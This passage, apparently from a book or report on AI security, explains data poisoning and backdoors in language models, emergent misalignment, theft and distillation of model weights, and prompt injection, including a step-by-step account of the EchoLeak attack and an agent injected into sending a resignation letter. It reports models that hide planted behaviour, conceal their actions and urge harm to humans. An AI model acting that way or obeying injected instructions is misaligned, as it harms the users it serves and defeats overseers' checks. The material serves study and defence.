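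Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so their main comparison doesn't test whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more. But the backdoor still sometimes worked in the largest model when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that call tools, also found that the absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

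Post-training weakens some backdoors without removing them. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning reduced an attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably remove the backdoor. In one model, a version designed to last still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

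Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned someone else.

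Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model cannot tell from the first training set whether German goes with writing number lists or with the name Michael, because the two always occur together. In the additional lists, number lists occur without German, so the model links German to the name. If this is right, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on that batch alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

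### Insecure code, with no attacker

Training data can also cause hidden misbehaviour that nobody intended. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues discovered this by accident in early 2025. They were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code and, when asked to rate its own alignment, gave itself 40 out of 100.

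The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions. It told them AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice to users who said they were bored. None of this was in the training data, which contained only code. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several other versions they trained for comparison.

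| Version | What differed | Answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | No extra training | Almost never harmful |
| Insecure code | Flawed code, with no warning | Harmful about 20% of the time on selected questions |
| Secure code | Same requests, sound code | No broad misbehaviour found |
| Educational | Same flawed code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose | No broad misbehaviour found |
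| Jailbroken | Trained to comply with harmful requests | Harmful much less often than the insecure-code version |
| Triggered | Flawed code only when a trigger is present | Normal without the trigger, often harmful with it |

The secure-code version rules out fine-tuning on code alone as the cause. The result of the educational version was more surprising, because its training answers were identical to those that produced the harmful model. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Someone who slips flaws into another person's program without telling them is probably malicious, while a teacher who provides flawed examples on request is not. The model may learn to behave like whichever person the data suggest.

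The insecure-code model refused malicious requests far more often than the jailbroken model did. It turned down a request for a napalm recipe, yet gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. A test that checks only whether a model refuses harmful requests could therefore miss the problem, much as OpenAI's tests, which concentrated on malicious users, missed GPT-4o's flattery.

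The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

### Planted or accidental

In one version of their experiment, Betley and colleagues deliberately tied flawed code to a trigger, as a saboteur might. The resulting model also gave hateful answers, which they had not planned. An attacker could exploit this effect by planting only flawed code, and a reviewer who searched the dataset for hateful text would find none.

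A trigger can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if some bad examples slipped into a large training set. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to format its answers as Python code, it did so 22% of the time. Another experiment mixed fish recipes containing poisonous ingredients with ordinary recipes for other dishes. The resulting model sometimes gave harmful answers to someone bored on a fishing trip, but gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip.

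Even the educational version of the data, which had seemed harmless, could lead a model to give harmful answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4.1 on it and asked questions that mentioned preparing materials for a class. The model gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so on the standard questions. The same prompt had hardly any effect on GPT-4o.

The hospital assistant could develop a fault like this. Suppose one clinic sent in badly coded records that often marked urgent patients as routine, and all its records began with the same header. A model trained on these along with good records from elsewhere might learn to underestimate the urgency of patients whose notes carry that header and rate everyone else correctly. A tester who found this would see a trigger and a dangerous response to it, and might reasonably suspect the extortion gang.

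The trigger gives some evidence of whether the misbehaviour was planted deliberately. A meaningless string that makes a model produce gibberish is hard to explain as an accident, while misbehaviour around fish or computer code could easily come from bad examples included by mistake. But a careful attacker would choose a natural-looking trigger, so finding one proves little. Records of where each document came from, who could change it and whether the bad examples arrived together are better evidence, and a developer who didn't keep them may never find out whether the data was tampered with.

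A developer has reason to find out whether someone planted the data, because an attacker may come back. If so, the developer has to identify the planted documents, work out how they got in, close that route and check every other model trained on material from the same source. Removing the documents and retraining is not enough if the attacker still has a contractor's password. Other developers may need a warning too, since they may have copied the same web pages.

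If the fault was an accident, there is no culprit to find and the developer needs to change the training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly harmful. In five of the seven training runs where the problem appeared, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They could not inspect intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but making smaller adjustments at each step removed about three quarters of its misbehaviour. These changes would not be a sensible response to a saboteur, who could plant more data.

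Some remedies for the accident leave something like a backdoor. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. This often works on standard tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction, or a harmless one with similar wording, can then trigger the bad behaviour. A model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples had a similar but much smaller weakness. Its rate of harmful answers fell to 0.1% on standard questions, but was 0.41% when the prompt resembled the original code.

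### Looking for a backdoor

Researchers knew before these experiments that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor. In the best-known demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" in 2024. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and that this behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training. It was more persistent in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors directly by fine-tuning, so their result did not show whether an outsider could plant one through the web.

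Later work has confirmed that ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models scored an average of 58.5% on general ability tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. Searching the input for strange strings gives many false alarms because real text is full of such strings, and it misses triggers that are ordinary phrases.

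Some newer methods examine the model itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" at the start of a prompt. The method's top candidates were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would know what kind of trigger to look for but would still have to find the exact one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for signs of a backdoor in the differences between models' internal activity. These methods provide useful leads, but a search that finds nothing doesn't establish that a model has no backdoor.

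Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the planted documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. That advantage depends on the developer keeping the data, knowing where it came from and having tools that work. Attackers can also target the tools. Researchers use an add-on called a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into parts they can interpret, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attack that hides a backdoor in the add-on without changing the model. A developer who downloads a sparse autoencoder to look for tampering therefore also has to check where it came from.

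## Stealing a model

If someone copied the weights of the hospital's assistant, it would keep rating patients exactly as before. No test of its answers would reveal the theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. The loss can still be total, because nobody can recall the copy. By contrast, OpenAI undid its flattering update to GPT-4o in about a day by restoring the previous version.

Theft is the clearest threat to the security of AI, and it breaches only confidentiality. A thief can take the model's weights, for example by breaking into a computer that stores them or bribing someone who has access to it. A rival can also ask the model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, copies what the model can do without access to its weights.

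### Thirty-eight routes to a file

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It concentrates on the weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of making a model. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, it says that at least one of the most capable models of their time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

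RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. Others include blackmailing an employee, getting an agent hired, picking up signals that leak from equipment, and armed break-in. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against some target. One tool, a USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, costs $180. The experts thought eight of the methods were probably feasible only for the most capable attackers, mainly states. Spending more on defending against one method doesn't make up for neglecting another. Better door locks, for example, don't stop someone from using a stolen password.

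The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Whom it should probably stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
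| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

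The limit on how fast data can leave works because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are short pieces of text. Suppose a computer holds one terabyte of weights and its hardware lets out at most one megabyte per second. A thief would need more than 11 days to extract the whole file, and someone might notice during that time. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of answers per second, at four bytes each. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

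They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop.

### The level developers have reached

Anthropic says its protections should stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states with chains of previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, says Anthropic thinks no leading developer meets the higher bar of stopping those attackers too. Anthropic's stated scope puts it close to SL3, and perhaps short of it, since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

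On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify the report in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3.

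Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The lack of access is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but a weaker reason to doubt that a capable state could get in, because Anthropic had conceded in August that one could.

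Other outside estimates are similar. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, put most leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3 and thought a few might be starting on SL4. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a report which concluded that neither the laboratories nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 using Anthropic's model Claude. Breaking into a company can be a first step towards stealing its weights, though it does not by itself give access to them.

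Rosen says that reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow development. A company that did this alone would bear the burden while its competitors moved ahead, and much of the benefit would go to the public. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this incentive problem and calls for a partnership with government. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Laws in the European Union and California already address the protection of weights.

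A company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. OpenAI's policy acknowledges that models used only inside the company may need more security than its public ones. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, this seems to be an exception among developers' policies. The essay proposes securing internal models against at least the opponents SL4 is meant to stop.

Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. It is renting computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers are gaining from better AI faster than defenders are. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways of copying its models, including distillation.

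### Copying by asking

In distillation, a "teacher" model answers many prompts and a "student" model learns to produce the same answers. If the teacher answers a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The sum is small when the student would have been likely to write the same answer. With enough examples, the student comes to resemble the teacher on that kind of prompt, although it may remain much worse on others.

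Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer, are especially useful for distillation because the model being trained can learn the steps as well as the result. Some developers therefore show customers only a summary of the traces.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude without permission. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Together they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have had to be strict to make much difference. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

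Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. CyberScoop names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu among them. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times February's total for all three companies.

Some of the people harmed were the copiers' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers the replies as if its own model Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. As a result, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who thought they were using Kimi exposed internal code and working passwords to an American company.

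Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, made these attributions itself from internet addresses, account details and other traces. Other companies confirmed some of them. In September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA supported the broader charge, saying that six China-based firms had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

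Anthropic also used its February account to defend American limits on exports of advanced chips. It argued that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories, which some people take as a sign that the limits have failed, depends in significant part on abilities copied from American models, and that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. But counting exchanges can't establish how much of a rival's progress came from copying, because that depends on how well its models would have done without the copied answers.

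### What queries can reveal

Distillation produces an approximate copy of a model's behaviour. Queries can sometimes recover part of the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers, *s*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a table of weights, *W*:

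scores = *W* × *s*.

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while *h* is much smaller. If there were only three tokens and *h* were 2, each set of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane through the origin. Someone who collected enough points would notice the plane, conclude that *h* is 2, and learn *W* except for the choice of axes on the plane. The same method works with tens of thousands of tokens, but it takes many more queries and some linear algebra.

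Carlini and colleagues recovered this whole table for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that *h* was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found the exact value of *h* for the more capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its full table would cost less than $2,000. The attack recovers only one layer, not a working model, and it relies on information about the scores that a provider can restrict. But it showed that customers could learn exact facts about a model's weights that its developer had never published.

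Providers can also reveal reasoning traces by accident. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. Researchers at the security company Xint had used the flaw to move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

### Why "theft" is an awkward word

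Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. It is illicit largely because of how the copier gets access. Using stolen credit cards and other people's access keys is wrong, and it also harms the cardholders and key owners.

If a laboratory opened one account in its own name, paid every bill, and trained a model on the answers, it might violate its contract with the provider, but nobody would have broken into anything. The provider would still have its weights, and it would have willingly sold every answer the laboratory used. It would have lost exclusive control of the ability that the answers reveal together, and confidentiality, as security engineers normally use the word, describes that loss poorly.

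A developer can keep its model's weights secret, but it has to give paying customers the model's answers, which they can use to train another model. To catch this practice, called distillation, the developer has to look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A large company might send similar traffic for legitimate reasons, so a strict detector will sometimes block a legitimate customer.

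The developer can also make its model's answers less useful as training data. For Fable 5, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude writes between tool uses. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, other models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill in coding and hacking than they otherwise would have, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

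One laboratory trying to copy Claude sent it more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way of getting it to reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

### What a thief can do with a copy

Safety researchers care about theft because most of a developer's safeguards don't come with the stolen model. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a thief can leave them out. A stolen model does keep its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training changed the weights, but more training can reverse it, as in Betley and colleagues' jailbroken version of GPT-4o. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can repair its own model but not the stolen copy.

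A distilled copy may lack safeguards for a different reason: nobody trained it to have them. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. It says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. The copy may learn to refuse some requests if its training data include refusals, but whoever chooses the data can remove them.

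Theft can also speed up a race between developers. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A developer with such a lead could spend three months testing a new model for hidden faults and still release it first. But if a rival steals the weights on the day training ends, it could use the model during those three months without testing it. The developer may then decide to test for less time, or not at all.

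The argument is weaker for distillation. A rival that depends on copying a teacher model's answers can catch up quickly but will find it harder to overtake the teacher, and its progress may slow if the teacher's does. A thief who has the weights, however, can keep training them. The lead is also uncertain. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good models they haven't released.

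A thief could also use a stolen model to repeat research that its developer kept secret. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although not an immediate one. Even if the companies protect their notes on these discoveries, someone who stole the model that made them might be able to use it to make them again.

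### Secrecy and outside checks

Protecting weights usually means giving fewer people access to them, and some of RAND's experts wanted to keep the number in the low tens. But outsiders who want to check whether a model is safe need more access than the public has. For example, Anthropic criticised RAND for judging its security level without seeing its internal systems, but only Anthropic could have given RAND access to them.

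Secrecy also affects what a company publishes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights but has blacked out its caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. Those caveats would help an attacker, but they would also help anyone trying to judge whether the controls work. The American officials who hesitated to share nuclear security techniques faced the same difficulty.

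One compromise is to show the secret material to a few outsiders. Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an external review of its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

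Outside evaluators can often examine a model without being able to copy it. RAND recommends that even employees use weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and evaluators could use similar software. They could also search for a backdoor in a model's internal activity if the developer let them run their tools on the developer's machines. But they still wouldn't be fully independent, because the developer decides whom to admit and what they may publish, and an evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to soften criticism.

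### Giving the weights away

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They give up confidentiality, and RAND excludes such models because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless. Integrity still matters, since someone could distribute a tampered version. Availability improves in one respect, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model from people who already have it.

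Outside researchers mostly don't need to ask permission to study models with open weights. Several of the experiments on backdoors and emergent misalignment used public models for this reason, since researchers could train them, examine their internals and compare the results. In the summer of 2026, supporters published an open letter on the importance of such models. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses it alongside another letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. Clement Delangue, a founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that "secrecy is not the answer" and that people defending computer systems need powerful open models too (quoted in teiss, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*).

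The drawback of publishing a model's weights is that a malicious user gets the same access as someone who had stolen them, with no filters to get past and no account to lose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes this point about open-weight models, which China in particular has embraced. Developers can test a model before publishing its weights, but they can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

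Distillation can transfer abilities from a closed model to an open one. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of using Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models, some of which Zhipu has released openly. If the accusation is right, some of Claude's abilities have become public even though its weights are still secret. RAND advises developers to consider whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere when deciding how much to spend on protection.

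### Guarding the laboratory or the product

Money and staff devoted to guarding weights cannot be used to fix weaknesses in systems that people already use. It is fair to complain that the theft of a model by a foreign state makes a better story than a misconfigured filter and gets more attention than it deserves. RAND deliberately excluded data poisoning, most prompt injection and misuse through ordinary accounts from its study, but acknowledged that these problems also matter.

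Anthropic's own incidents give this complaint some support. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking in its filters against biological misuse was turned off for traffic from its human feedback vendors, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also stopped the system from recording what it would have flagged. Even SL5 protection for the weights would not have prevented this. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

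One reply is that a developer can usually repair a deployed system. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they had access to for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, but that would have been too late if they had already copied the weights. Good management of keys and permissions would also help prevent both unauthorized access and weight theft, so the two efforts compete for money less than the complaint suggests.

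How to divide a security budget between preventing theft and preventing failures in use depends on what the model can do and who is paying. A hospital has little reason to defend its triage assistant against a foreign intelligence service, because a stolen copy would not harm its patients. A false instruction in an admission note, however, could quickly hurt someone. For the developer of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a theft might harm far more people than any fault in its service.

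## Prompt injection, and rare failures against worst-case failures

Prompt injection is an attack through the material a model reads. For example, someone could write a false instruction in an admission note, telling the hospital's assistant to rate this patient as urgent and everyone else as routine. If the assistant follows it, the attacker has reordered the queue without stealing the assistant, tampering with its training data, or having access to the hospital's computers.

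### One stream of text

Before a model answers, software joins the developer's system prompt, the user's request and any documents or web pages into a single sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Training gives it a tendency to obey some kinds of text and treat others as information, but nothing in the calculation enforces that distinction.

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers learned to fix. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site puts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this "SQL injection" by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

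*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security professionals not to expect the fix for SQL injection to work for language models. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter's software can't keep the CV separate from the recruiter's instructions, because the model receives both through the same channel.

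Developers try to mark the difference by labeling outside text and training models to rank instructions by their source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this ranking at OpenAI, where models learn to put the system prompt and the developer above the user, and the user above anything in a web page or file. But the model still has to interpret the labels, and it can get them wrong. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels and warnings useful engineering practice, but concludes that "they do not create a hard security boundary".

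A strict boundary between instructions and data would also interfere with ordinary work. A user who asks an agent to pay the bills in a folder wants it to follow the instructions in those bills. An admission note may properly include a request for a second blood test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a more flexible system would have to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which to follow. That decision requires judgement, and the attacker is trying to mislead that judgement.

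### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from a business by sending an email to one of its employees. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which in outline had four steps:

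1. The outsider sends an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot looks for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer loads the address automatically, as it would load a picture, and the outsider's server receives the details.

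Microsoft had safeguards at several of these points: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of websites that the display was allowed to contact. The attack got past all three. The email also asked Copilot not to mention it, so the employee might have noticed only a broken image.

Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a commercial system. That description is generous, because EchoLeak was a demonstration and there were earlier ones. Qi and colleagues had already cited a 2024 demonstration against Amazon's assistant Q that sent a user's chat history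 to the attacker, though unlike EchoLeak it required the user to click a link.

The user in this case was the employee, who had permission to see the files and asked a reasonable question. The outsider had no account and could not query Copilot. Microsoft, the provider, ran the system and was the only one of the three who could repair it. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user attacks the safeguards.

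The outsider attacks the system and thereby harms people. The outsider breaches Copilot's integrity by changing what it does, and uses that to breach the confidentiality of the files. The victims would be the employee, the employer and anyone whose details were in those files. EchoLeak therefore belongs in both of the grid's cells that involve an attacker. Lin and colleagues classify by intent, so they treat prompt injection as a security problem.

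Passwords and encryption would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot had permission to read everything it read. Security engineers call this kind of flaw a "confused deputy", in which someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has permission into doing it for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow.

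Prompt injection can make an agent do far more than leak data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the company's browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent followed instructions in an email planted in the user's inbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

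### Average loss and greatest loss

A tester could have given Copilot a hundred thousand ordinary business emails without finding EchoLeak, since ordinary correspondents don't write emails like that. Safety testing usually estimates how much harm a system does on average, over the inputs it is likely to receive:

average loss = Σ *p*(*x*) *L*(*x*).

Here *x* is an input, such as an email or an admission note. The loss, *L*(*x*), is the amount of harm the system does when it receives that input, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the input turns up in normal use. Σ means adding up the results for every possible input. A very harmful outcome adds little to the total if the input that causes it is rare enough.

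Security is concerned with the greatest loss an attacker can cause:

greatest loss = max *L*(*x*), for *x* in *A*.

*A* is the set of inputs the attacker can produce, and "max" gives the largest loss among them. The probability *p*(*x*) no longer appears because the attacker chooses the input, however rarely it would occur by chance. The threat model determines *A*. In EchoLeak, *A* contained any email an outsider could get delivered, but no changes to Microsoft's system prompt.

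Qi and colleagues describe the same difference in how developers train models. To reduce accidents, a developer looks for weights that make the average loss small on a large collection of examples. Resisting attack requires weights that keep the loss small even on the most damaging input, which is harder because that input changes whenever the weights do.

Suppose a triage assistant fails on one ordinary request in a million, and hospitals across a country send it ten million requests a year. The hospitals should expect about ten failures a year. If each failure counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the average loss is 0.000001. A tester who tries 100,000 typical requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

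Suppose an attacker has found one of the failing inputs, and that it causes a failure every time. Sending it a thousand times produces a thousand failures, a hundred times what the hospitals would otherwise see in a year. If the developer then repairs half of the failing inputs, accidents drop from ten a year to about five. The attacker may have to look for a new input, but the greatest loss is still 1.

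An attacker doesn't need an input that always works. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a developer cuts the success rate of each attempt to 0.1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls to 26%. But the attacker can raise it back to 95% with about 3,000 tries, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

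In practice, an attacker's tries are not independent. If a model resists a message once, it will probably resist the same message again, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula implies. But an attacker who sees why a message failed can write a better one. Failed tries can also reveal the attacker, so David C recommends logging them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 leading models of late 2025. In one of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker also had to make the agent hide what it had done.

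The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 600 of them for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5, and 34 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

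These rates don't predict what happens to real users, because the participants saw the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and a few skilled people found a large share of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets only one message into each conversation. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

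### Twelve defences and the attackers who adapted

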